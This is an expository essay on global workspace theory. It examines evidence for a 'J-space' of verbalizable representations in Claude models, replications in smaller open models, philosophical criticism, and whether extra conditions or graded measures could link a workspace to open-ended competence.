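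The Perceiver came closer to meeting the workspace conditions. It reads large inputs, such as images and sound, into a much smaller set of internal vectors, whose contents affect what it reads next. Butlin, Long and colleagues thought it arguably lacked global broadcast, because these vectors send nothing back to the input side and only some output modules act on their contents. Juliani, Kanai and Sasai had judged the same architecture to be a functional workspace, using criteria that require broadcast only to relevant modules.

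Both assessments were about architecture, and a Transformer's architecture alone can't show whether training has reserved part of the residual stream for information that many later computations use.

### Finding what a model could say

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported evidence of such a division inside the company's Claude models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for internal representations that a model is poised to put into words, whether or not it does. This was a sensible place to start because people can usually report what they are conscious of.

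Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects what the model writes from then on. Write *h*(*l*, *t*) for the stream at layer *l* and position *t*. For each layer, they computed

*J*(*l*) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*),

where *t*′ is the same position or a later one, and the average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. The result is a matrix that converts a change at layer *l* into its typical effect on the final layer. The model's own output step then turns that effect into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

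The averaging matters because a representation has different effects in different contexts. Strengthening "spider" might make a model more likely to write "8" in answer to a question about legs and "silk" in a sentence about webs. Averaging over a thousand unrelated prompts cancels out most of these effects and leaves mainly a tendency to say "spider". An older method, the logit lens, skips the matrix and feeds the middle layers straight into the output step. It works well in late layers but less reliably in earlier ones.

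The lens gives each token its own direction in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the activity that a few of these directions can produce together. Typically about 25 directions are active at once, and they never account for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activity, after subtracting what random directions would explain. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, notes that this doesn't mean the J-space takes up 10% of the model's dimensions or holds 10% of its information.

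The figure of 25 also overstates how many separate ideas fit. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of them at any moment across all the relevant layers, and one or two in a single layer. When the list was of animals, the lens soon showed nearly all of them, including animals that Claude had not yet read. Claude was apparently representing the category through many of its members.

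Meaningful words appear in the readout only from about 38% of the way through the network. In roughly the last 8%, the readout mostly shows the token the model is about to write.

### Swapping one concept for another

Finding a word with the lens doesn't show that the model uses it, so Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept for another and checked whether the answer changed. To give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Claude has to identify the spider before it can answer "8", although "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers measured how strongly the activity pointed towards "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two values and changed nothing else, and Claude answered "6", the number of legs on an ant.

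On 50 questions with a hidden step like this one, the swap made the matching new answer the model's top answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested, and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the hidden step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers themselves. This suggests that the model computes the answer from the hidden step, rather than that the swap changes the answer directly through a trace of "8" already in the "spider" direction.

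The researchers also compared the J-space with the rest of the model's activity. For 90 such questions, they obtained a representation of the hidden concept without the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside made up only about 10–15% of the representation's variance.

| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| The lens directions for the two concepts | 60% |
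| The part inside the J-space | 61% |
| The part outside the J-space | 28% |
| The part outside, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

The fall from 28% to 6% suggests that the outside part works mostly by changing the J-space at later layers.

Gurnee and colleagues tested for broadcast by applying the same swap to different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, the language and the continent to "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia". But across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when its strength was doubled. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Many of the failures involved concepts that the lens had detected only weakly, so the lens may be partly responsible.

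Other information has a large effect on Claude's writing without passing through the J-space. In one test, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude then identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. So the knowledge that the passage was Spanish must also have existed in a form that the swap didn't change.

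### What survives without the J-space

If flexible reasoning depends on the J-space, removing the J-space should damage reasoning more than routine abilities. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at each position in the text, across a band of layers. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid simply deleting the answer.

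Claude still wrote fluently, but its accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell to near zero under the heaviest ablation. On 14 tasks, it did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, classifying sentiment, judging grammar, finding the odd one out and extracting answers from a passage. It did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at analogies, simple ciphers, summaries, trivia, translation and sonnets.

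This result fits the theory reasonably well, though the two groups of tasks don't divide exactly into routine and flexible thought. Trivia questions often need only one remembered fact, while some multiple-choice questions need reasoning. In every task where performance held up, the model chose among options or copied from the text, whereas it had to produce its own answer in the tasks where performance dropped. The ablation may therefore have partly damaged Claude's ability to find words. That can't be the whole explanation, because continuing a Spanish passage also means producing words, and the language swap left that ability intact.

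Claude's performance on mathematics problems held up much better when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps replaced what the model would otherwise have held in the J-space. If so, a model that normally relies on an internal workspace can do some of that work in writing instead.

### Resemblances to the brain

Dehaene and Naccache, whose theory inspired the experiments, called the discovery a landmark. They recognised several features of the human workspace: its contents are reportable, few in number, widely connected and usable for many purposes, while routine processing happens elsewhere. They were especially interested that training had produced these features without anyone designing them, and suggested that a workspace may be "a universal computational solution to the problem of flexible processing".

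They also proposed tests from human psychology, and the Anthropic team adapted some of them. In one, Claude read a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and was told either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing the "France" direction from the earlier workspace layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name another country. People seem to need conscious control to hold back an obvious response in this way.

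The largest difference Dehaene and Naccache saw between Claude and the brain is that Claude has almost no recurrence. Loops between brain regions keep a thought active, whereas a Transformer sends information through its layers once for each token. They allow that successive layers could stand in for successive moments, and that a model that reads its own output has a kind of loop.

They also found the evidence for ignition incomplete, and Gurnee and colleagues then ran a new experiment. They fed Claude blends of two country names, such as 60% of one and 40% of the other. In the early layers, the model's activity changed smoothly with the proportions. From about the layer where the J-space begins, it jumped from one country to the other at a threshold. The neuronal theory predicts this abrupt change, but ignition also requires feedback that sustains the winning representation, and there is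 no such feedback here.

If brains and language models both developed a workspace, that would be good evidence that a workspace is useful. It would be weaker evidence that flexible thought requires one, since two systems can arrive at the same good solution even when others exist. Language models also learn from human writing, so they aren't a fully independent case.

### A set, a stream or a workspace

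How much Gurnee and colleagues found is a separate question from how useful it is. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, two of whom led the 2023 survey, distinguish three increasingly strong claims.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Privileged set | Some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning |
| Privileged stream | Those representations also form a unified whole, for example through shared mechanisms |
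| Full workspace | The stream also connects specialised modules and broadcasts to all of them |

They think the evidence for a privileged set is strong. There could be a set without a stream if, for example, some representations served arithmetic and others served creative writing, each through its own mechanisms and with little effect on the other. The lens would find both kinds, because both affect what the model might say.

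There are signs of a stream. Earlier contents influence later ones. For example, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in turn while Claude worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. Some attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text, also seem to specialise in relaying J-space contents. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues added a concept to the model's activity and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Disabling the top 1% of these heads cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads did not lower it.

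Butlin and his co-authors still find this inconclusive. The heads' scores are averages, so each head might carry only a fragment of the J-space, and nobody yet knows how information gets into the J-space. They also point out that a method designed to find influential directions could be expected to find ones with wide effects. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that in some parts of the network about a hundred times as many components connect to J-space directions as to ordinary ones, but the same objection applies to this finding.

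A full workspace would also need modules, and Gurnee and colleagues say they have not shown any. A language model may instead consist of many overlapping circuits, some simple and some elaborate. In that case, it is unclear what broadcasting to "all modules" would mean. Butlin and his co-authors don't object to the name "global workspace", but they think the evidence establishes much less than the 2023 list requires.

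### A partial replication and a charge of triviality

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, tried the lens on an open model called Qwen 3.6 27B and considers the core claims replicated. Swaps between languages worked, and instructions to think about a concept had a moderate effect, but tests of planned rhymes and mental arithmetic failed, perhaps because of experimental error or because the model is weaker than Claude. On factual questions with a hidden step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the step, so those questions may not have required two separate steps. The replication is therefore weakest on hidden reasoning, which matters most for competence.

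Nanda also explains why a model should have something like the J-space. A model that solves (3 + 4) × 2 without writing anything down has to store the 7 somewhere between its layers. Many circuits may produce a 7 and many others may use one, so it is efficient for them all to use the same format. He calls the result a "cognitive space" or working memory, and takes no strong position on whether to call it a global workspace.

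This argument makes the discovery more believable but less distinctive. Ordinary computer programs also keep intermediate results where several later steps can read them, and nobody concludes that they have a global workspace.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a harsher version of this complaint. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he argues that a workspace theory stripped to the minimum is only a theory of reportability and is scientifically trivial. *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* quotes his charge that the researchers dropped most requirements except those that "naturally go along with reportability".

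Hoel is right that the definition is much looser than the published lists, but the results aren't trivial. The lens selects representations for their effect on future words. That doesn't guarantee that one swap will redirect questions about both capitals and continents, or that the model will keep writing Spanish after naming the language as French.

### The lens in weaker models

Gurnee and colleagues studied large models and did not know whether smaller ones have a J-space. In *Small models have a global workspace*, one researcher looked for one in five models with between 124 million and 1.7 billion parameters. The test again used questions with a hidden step, and the researcher tried swaps only on those the model had answered correctly.

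| Model | Correct answers, out of 90 | Swaps that changed the answer to match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | 7 | 0 of 7 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 28 | 11 of 28 |
| Qwen3 base model, 1.7 billion | 37 | 18 of 37 |

The counts are small, but the difference between the two families is unlikely to be luck. Swaps succeeded in 32 of 73 trials (44%) with the Qwen models and failed in all 22 with GPT-2. If the chance of success were the same in GPT-2, 22 straight failures would happen about three times in a million. The base model had no assistant training, so that training can't be the cause of the effect. The researcher credits modern pretraining but can't separate the effects of data and architecture, because both changed between 2019 and 2025.

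GPT-2 may not be a clear example of a model without a J-space, however. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner, found that the Jacobian lens predicted GPT-2's next token worse than the logit lens at nearly every layer, and that it also did worse on later tokens. This makes it more likely that the lens simply fits GPT-2 badly, though predicting tokens isn't the same as finding a workspace. Swaps are also sensitive to their settings. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens*, which offers ready-made lenses for 36 open models, notes that swaps are easy to overdo in smaller models and work better there when applied to fewer layers.

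The smallest Qwen model got only 8 of the 90 questions right, about half as many as the larger GPT-2, yet three of its eight swaps worked. Something like a J-space can apparently exist in a model that is bad at the kind of reasoning the J-space is supposed to support. The models also did poorly on reporting. Each gave at most one valid answer that could be read with the lens beforehand.

### Two readings of "necessary"

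Whether competence requires a workspace depends on what counts as one. On a strict definition, a workspace must meet every condition on the 2023 list, and the agent that Dossa and colleagues trained to find noisy objects comes closer to this than a large language model does.

| Condition | Dossa and colleagues' agent | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel modules | Yes, for sight and hearing | None identified |
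| Limited store with selection | Yes, at least when small | Few contents at once, but unknown means of selection |
| Broadcast to all modules | Yes | To many later components, not to earlier ones |
| State-dependent attention | Yes | Some evidence |

An agent with one narrow task fits the list better than models that can write software, translate and prove theorems. So if the list is read strictly, open-ended competence doesn't require meeting it.

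That conclusion is fairly secure, but some rows support it more strongly than others. Researchers haven't identified separable modules inside language models, but they may yet find them. The broadcast row is firmer because the architecture prevents anything a late layer computes from reaching an early one within a single pass.

A defender could answer that the text completes the loop. Once Claude has written a token, every layer can use it on the next pass, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing and rereading may be one way the model uses its workspace. But the text preserves everything the model has written, and a loop doesn't supply the missing modules. Claude can also answer the spider question in a single token, before the loop begins.

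On a loose reading, a workspace is only a small set of representations that many later computations can use. There is good evidence that Claude has one, and mixed but encouraging evidence that other models do. No highly capable language model has clearly been shown to lack one, so open-ended competence may require a workspace in this sense.

The loose claim is also much less informative. The lamp robot has a workspace in this sense, and the smallest Qwen model seems to have one too. If almost any system that computes in several steps ends up with one, a workspace could be necessary for competence, as memory is, without explaining why some systems can do so much more than others.

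Ablation can't settle whether the loose claim is true because, as with Phua's agent, it shows only what the model came to rely on during training. To find out whether a model could become as broadly capable without a J-space, researchers would have to penalise shared representations of this kind throughout training, then test the model across the same range of tasks.

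## Conditions that might tie a workspace to competence

Even if a workspace can't explain differences in competence by itself, it might partly explain them in combination with something the published lists omit. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long describe how a list could omit something essential. Researchers developed workspace theory mainly by comparing conscious with unconscious states in people. Such comparisons reveal only what differs between the two, so they would miss a "background condition" that people meet all the time. Comparing struck matches with unstruck ones would likewise show that friction matters, but it wouldn't show that matches also need oxygen to light.

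They are concerned with consciousness, but competence may have background conditions too. The people in these experiments had good senses, large memories and a lifetime of learning, whether or not they noticed a particular stimulus.

Call a candidate for the missing condition X. It should exclude systems like the lamp robot, which have a workspace but little competence. Researchers should be able to check for X without measuring competence itself. And among systems that have X, the workspace should still make a difference. That difference is

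Δ = P(competent | workspace and X) − P(competent | X but no workspace),

where the systems are otherwise alike and "competent" means above an agreed standard of range and transfer. If Δ is close to zero, X explains the competence and the workspace adds nothing.

### Modules capable of sophisticated work

The 2023 list required several specialised modules that could operate in parallel. In their July 2026 commentary on Anthropic's findings, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long added that the modules must be "capable of sophisticated internal computational work". They don't explain the addition, but it fits the traditional picture, in which each module performs fairly sophisticated tasks by itself.

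The new wording excludes the smallest systems. The lamp robot's light module passes on its sensor's reading and controls one flag. Everything the module does with a broadcast fits in a table of ten rows, one for each combination of the slot's five possible contents and the flag's two settings. The five-neuron system is also excluded, because each of its modules is a single neuron.

Although the wording sets no threshold, researchers could compare modules by how many operations each one needs to produce its output. They could do this without testing the whole system, but the count wouldn't measure usefulness, since a module could perform many operations to calculate something nobody needs, such as the millionth digit of pi.

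Systems with a narrow range of abilities can still meet such conditions. The agent that Dossa and colleagues trained has neural networks for sight and hearing that can handle scans of real buildings, but it only finds objects that make noise. Sophisticated modules may also produce no information that is useful to each other. If a workspace connected a chess program to a program that predicts tides, removing the workspace would make no difference to either program.

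### A code that modules can share

VanRullen and Kanai's learned code addresses that problem because it lets one module use another's results. Requiring such a code excludes the lamp robot but not the small shape-matching network that Devillers and colleagues built.

A researcher can easily check for a shared code by translating a picture's code into the language module's code and back, then measuring how much it has changed. There is also direct evidence that a shared code makes the workspace useful, since it let an agent trained on lists of properties do the same task from pictures.

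Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that the code has to be learned. They imagine a machine that assembles an exact duplicate of a person out of inanimate parts. The duplicate's brain has had no training, but they think the duplicate would be conscious. The example is even stronger for competence, because the duplicate could immediately do whatever the original could. The modules have to be able to read one another's messages, however they came to do so.

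They also doubt that a workspace must copy a module's activity, since that would require a matching neuron in the workspace for every neuron in the module. More plausibly, a pattern in the module causes a different pattern with the same content in the workspace. Both objections seem right, but accepting them makes the condition easier to meet, since Hearsay-II's hand-written labels also carried content from one module to another.

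### Chains of operations

People often handle an unfamiliar task by using familiar operations in a new order. A workspace could support this if its contents determined which module acted next. The addition network couldn't choose modules this way because its router had no access to the digit in the workspace, but a much simpler program can.

Suppose a workspace holds one whole number. One module halves the number, and the other triples it and adds 1. Both produce a result at every step. If the current number is even, the first module's result replaces it, and if it is odd, the second module's result replaces it. The program then broadcasts the new number to both modules. Starting from 7, the sequence begins 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26 and reaches 1 after 16 steps. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps.

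This program has two parallel modules, a store that holds half of what they produce, broadcast to both modules, and selection that depends on the store's content. It can produce very long chains but does only one thing. The workspace isn't useful, because a short loop of ordinary code would give the same numbers.

A stricter condition would require the system to find the right chain of operations for a new problem. Finding the chain is usually the hard part, since a computer can in principle carry out any calculation by combining a few simple operations. But a researcher who tests whether a system can find chains for many kinds of new problem is already measuring open-ended competence.

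### Simulating actions

Shanahan built his robot controller around a proposal by Cotterill and Hesslow that thought is internally simulated interaction with the environment. The controller can follow a series of predictions several actions ahead, yet its world contains only three cylinders, so a small system can meet this condition too.

Researchers can detect simulation by checking whether the image of an object enters the workspace before the robot has turned towards it. Shanahan also calculated how much the pattern in the workspace revealed about the pattern in each association area, which showed when a broadcast was reaching that area. Neither check involves counting the tasks the robot can do.

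The workspace matters less here than it appears to. Shanahan notes that several robotics researchers had already drawn on the idea of internal simulation, while robotics had so far neglected the global workspace. AlphaZero explores future positions without a workspace. Shanahan combined the two ideas because he thought simulation could account for the content of conscious thought but not for the difference between conscious and unconscious activity, which workspace theory was meant to explain.

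### Self-monitoring

In 2017 Dehaene, Lau and Kouider proposed that a conscious machine would need both global availability, which a workspace provides, and self-monitoring. Dehaene and Naccache describe self-monitoring as the capacity to gather information about oneself and use it in reasoning. A self-monitoring system detects its errors, estimates how likely it is to reach a goal, and can partly identify what information it lacks. Dehaene and Naccache link this capacity to flexibility, since a system that has to send information where it is needed must have a model of its own abilities.

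Self-monitoring can vary while competence stays the same. Suppose two systems each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and mark every answer as "sure" or "unsure". The first marks 55 of its 60 right answers and 5 of its 40 wrong answers as "sure". The second marks 36 right answers and 24 wrong ones as "sure", which is 60% of each group. Only the first system's marks indicate which answers are more likely to be right.

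The self-model in Phua's agent is a simple form of self-monitoring, and the lamp robot could have some too. A programmer could add a short module that monitors the slot and submits "stuck" at full strength whenever "dark" and "low" have alternated for six steps. If the broadcast of "stuck" put the robot into reverse, it would leave the wall, which would fix its most obvious fault but barely expand what it can do.

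Evidence from language models also suggests that a system can have a workspace without monitoring itself. According to Dehaene and Naccache, Claude's base model already had a J-space but didn't seem to monitor itself, and the later training that turned it into an assistant added self-monitoring. But self-monitoring doesn't necessarily affect what a system does. When Anthropic's researchers supplied an answer that went against Claude's preferences, words such as "BUT" appeared in the J-space, yet Claude didn't go back and argue for the option it preferred. As with any other message in a workspace, what a self-monitor detects adds to competence only if something in the system uses it.

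### Thought, agency and a point of view

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider further conditions for consciousness, including the capacity to think, agency, and having a point of view. They expect language agents, which are programs built around a language model, to meet these conditions more easily than very small systems would.

Having a point of view is the easiest condition to define. Drawing on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they describe it as systematically distinguishing changes caused by one's own actions from changes that come from outside. They suggest giving a language agent this ability by keeping a list of the changes it has caused.

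The lamp robot could meet this definition as easily as a language agent could, by keeping the same kind of list. Switching on the lamp reduces the darkness signal from 0.6 to 0.1, so the program could record a drop that follows its own command as "mine" and any other drop as "outside", for example when someone opens the curtains.

Agency has the same difficulty. If an agent is anything that acts to bring about a particular state, a thermostat may be an agent. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long describe a richer kind of agent, which deliberates about its options in light of its goals and may reflect on the goals themselves. Requiring this kind of agency would exclude the robot, but deliberating well about many sorts of options is a large part of competence.

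Thought is even harder to separate from competence. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini follow the philosopher David Chalmers in counting judging, wondering, believing and desiring as thinking. If a belief only has to carry information and guide action, the symbol "dark" in the robot's slot might count as one. If a belief must also combine with countless others in reasoning, the robot has none, but testing for such beliefs would require testing reasoning on many subjects.

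### Learning, and many different modules

Requiring a system to learn would exclude the lamp robot but not the seven-neuron network that Herzog and colleagues described. Requiring it to learn new kinds of task would also exclude the network, but that ability is what open-ended competence means.

A workspace could have many modules without general competence, even though more modules allow more combinations (100 modules form 4,950 pairs). A large building may have hundreds of detectors for smoke, heat, gas, leaks and open doors. Suppose they all feed an alarm panel that shows the most urgent alert, sends it to every device, and then gives priority to signals from the same floor. This system would have a workspace with many modules of several kinds, but it would only raise alarms. A minimum number of modules would also need an independent justification to avoid seeming arbitrary.

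Another option is to require particular kinds of module. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long mention theories on which consciousness depends on perceiving the condition of one's own body, or on combining information about the body, the environment and objectives in a common framework. The lamp robot has light and touch sensors, and its battery sensor gives it a crude form of body perception. A list of required kinds is of little use unless it also specifies how good each module must be.

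The number and kind of modules seem to matter less than whether each module has knowledge that the others lack and can use. Dividing knowledge this way made the workspace valuable in He and Wu's network, but it didn't extend the network beyond six types of question.

### General intelligence as part of the test

In *Cognitive theories of consciousness and the trivial realization argument*, Shevlin suggests avoiding trivial cases altogether by making explicit people's rough criteria for consciousness, such as some degree of general intelligence, and applying them to the whole system. The system's broad behavioural capacities would then determine whether it counts as conscious, so the lamp robot would fail whatever its slot contained.

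Shevlin doesn't want the test to follow every intuition, because writing the criteria down may reveal that some intuitions contradict each other. He also leaves open how to reconcile the proposal with theories about which states within a system are conscious. One possibility is to use general intelligence to identify conscious systems, then use the workspace to identify their conscious states.

This approach is reasonable for consciousness, since it doesn't try to explain general intelligence, but it doesn't work for competence. Any system with a workspace and general intelligence has open-ended competence, but general intelligence alone guarantees that, just as a car with a top speed of 300 kilometres an hour is fast whether or not it has a red stripe. If X is general intelligence, both probabilities in the formula for Δ are 1, so Δ is zero and the workspace makes no difference.

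### Too thin or too rich

Most of the other candidates come in a thin version, which researchers can check separately, and a rich version, which would exclude narrow systems.

| Candidate | Thin version | Small or narrow system that meets it | Rich version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated modules | Each module does a lot of computation | Dossa and colleagues' agent | Modules together have the skills most tasks need |
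| Shared code | Content survives translation | Devillers and colleagues' network | The code can express almost any idea |
| Chaining | Content selects the next operation | Halving and tripling program | The system finds chains for new kinds of problem |
| Internal simulation | Predictions come before actions | Shanahan's robot | Predictions are accurate in unfamiliar situations |
| Self-monitoring | Confidence matches accuracy | Phua's agent | The system knows its limits on any kind of task |
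| Point of view | Own effects kept apart from outside ones | Lamp robot with a list | The system understands its own role in most situations |
| Learning | Performance improves with practice | Seven-neuron network | The system learns new kinds of task |

Tying a workspace to competence poses a dilemma. Thin versions of the workspace conditions admit systems that can do very little, while rich versions exclude those systems only by assuming much of the competence that the workspace was supposed to explain.

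Requiring all the thin versions together would exclude every system in the table. But an engineer could probably build a system that met them all, perhaps a robot that learns about three cylinders, predicts what it will see and records its own mistakes. Its abilities would still be narrow because its world is narrow, and none of the thin versions requires a varied world.

### Skilled parts and a versatile whole

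The dilemma is weaker for conditions on a system's parts. A hospital can treat hundreds of illnesses, more than any one member of its staff could. We can explain this without circularity by citing each specialist's skill and the way they refer patients to one another. Skilled modules could explain a versatile system in the same way, even if each module did only one thing.

A researcher could test this explanation by giving each module the same tasks on its own and listing the tasks that at least one module can do. If the whole system can do tasks that aren't on the list, the modules' individual skills can't account for them, and the way the modules work together becomes a plausible explanation.

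A workspace does not explain a system's breadth when one part already has it. CTM-AI, the working version of the Blums' machine, includes large language models among its processors. The agent that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose has separate modules for perception, for beliefs, and for desires and plans, but a language model does all the relevant information processing. Their proposed changes do not alter the model's training or structure. The model could translate or write code before anyone added a workspace, so the agent's range would be little evidence of what the workspace contributed. A fair test therefore needs modules that are each good at something but far narrower than the whole system.

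Researchers can also measure how much the value of a workspace depends on the modules. Let *W* be 1 with a workspace and 0 without one, and let *M* be 1 for strong modules and 0 for weak ones. The invented example of two ten-module systems then becomes

range = 3 + 27*M* + *W* + 39*MW*.

The last term is the interaction, the extra gain from having both a workspace and good modules. A large interaction in real systems would be good evidence that a workspace contributes to competence when the modules are good. The definition of a workspace would not have to include good modules.

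The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose adding a workspace increased the number of kinds of task a system could do from 3 to 6 with weak modules and from 30 to 60 with strong ones. The interaction would be 27 kinds of task measured as a difference, but it would disappear measured as a ratio, because the workspace doubled the range in both cases. Researchers would also have to train all four versions (weak and strong modules, each with and without a workspace) from the start instead of removing the workspace afterwards. Experiments on small networks have mostly changed the workspace and left the strength of the modules alone, so researchers can't calculate the interaction from them.

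### Degrees instead of thresholds

Albantakis asks what distinguishes a small workspace from a larger one if global broadcast is all that matters. A graded measure could distinguish them without drawing a line between systems that have a workspace and systems that don't. Researchers could then ask whether competence increases with the measure.

Kanai's control-theoretic measure, published in August 2026, is one attempt. It treats a group of units as a possible workspace and the rest of the network as its surroundings. In a linear network, the group's state *z* changes according to

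*z*(*t* + 1) = *Mz*(*t*) + *Ru*(*t*), and the group sends out *y*(*t*) = *Sz*(*t*).

Here *u* is the activity of the surroundings. The matrix *R* describes what the group receives, *M* what happens inside it, and *S* what it sends. A signal entering the group affects its output *n* + 1 steps later through the product *SM*ⁿ*R*. The measure combines these products for several values of *n* and separates them into independent channels with strengths η₁, η₂ and so on. The sum of these strengths is *Q*, which Kanai splits into capacity and alignment.

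The effective number of channels is

*D* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ = ηᵢ/*Q*.

Two equally strong channels give *D* = 2. If one carries 99% of the total strength and the other 1%, *D* is about 1.06. *G*, calculated similarly, measures how evenly the signals spread over all the routes from one module to another, and its maximum is 1. Kanai uses the score *Q* × (*D*/*k*) × *G* to search for a workspace among groups of *k* units.

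In a simulated network of 64 units, a planted group of four scored 3.24, the highest of all 635,376 possible groups of that size. A densely connected hub scored 0.67. A faster search found all four planted units in 45 of 50 other simulated networks. The measure can evidently detect a certain kind of organisation, but none of these networks had a task to perform, so a high score is possible without any competence.

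An even smaller network can reach the maximum on every part of the measure that has a maximum. It has four modules of one unit each and a workspace of two units. Modules 1 and 3 send to the first workspace unit, and modules 2 and 4 send to the second. Both workspace units send to all four modules. Every connection has a weight of 0.5, except those from the second workspace unit to modules 2 and 4, which have a weight of −0.5.

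| | Six-unit network | Kanai's planted group |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 1 | 0.98 |
| Effective channels per workspace unit | 1 | 0.96 |
| Spread over routes between modules | 1 | 0.93 |

The six-unit network only adds and subtracts numbers. *Q* has no fixed maximum, and doubling the strength of every connection into and out of the workspace would quadruple *Q* without giving the network any new ability.

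Kanai also applied the measure to recordings from electrodes on the brains of four macaques, made over 11 days, both while the animals were awake and while they were under deep anaesthesia. The results for groups of four recording channels show why a single score can mislead.

| Measure | Anaesthesia relative to waking |
|---|---|
| Capacity | 2.36 |
| Alignment | 0.91 |
| *Q* | 2.13 |
| Effective channels | 0.95 |
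| Spread between modules | 0.98 |
| Search score | 1.98 |

The search score nearly doubled in anaesthetised animals, which could do nothing. Anaesthesia makes brain activity slow, strong and very regular, which increases *Q*. Alignment fell, as one might expect, but only by 9%, and the small decreases in channels and spread could be due to chance. Kanai presents this as a preliminary application rather than a test of workspace theory, and recommends reporting the parts of the score separately.

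The measure also leaves out much of what the published lists require, including competition between contents, the reason they enter one at a time, and the control of attention. It doesn't determine how large the group should be or how to divide the rest of the network into modules, and both choices affect the score. Comparing the lamp robot's score with a brain's would make little sense.

Comparing versions of the same system would be more informative. Researchers could keep the modules and the size of the workspace fixed, vary alignment or the number of channels, and count the kinds of task each version learns. They would need to measure the system while it was working, because in one of Kanai's simulations the highest-scoring group changed from visual to multimodal to auditory as the input changed, although the connections stayed the same.
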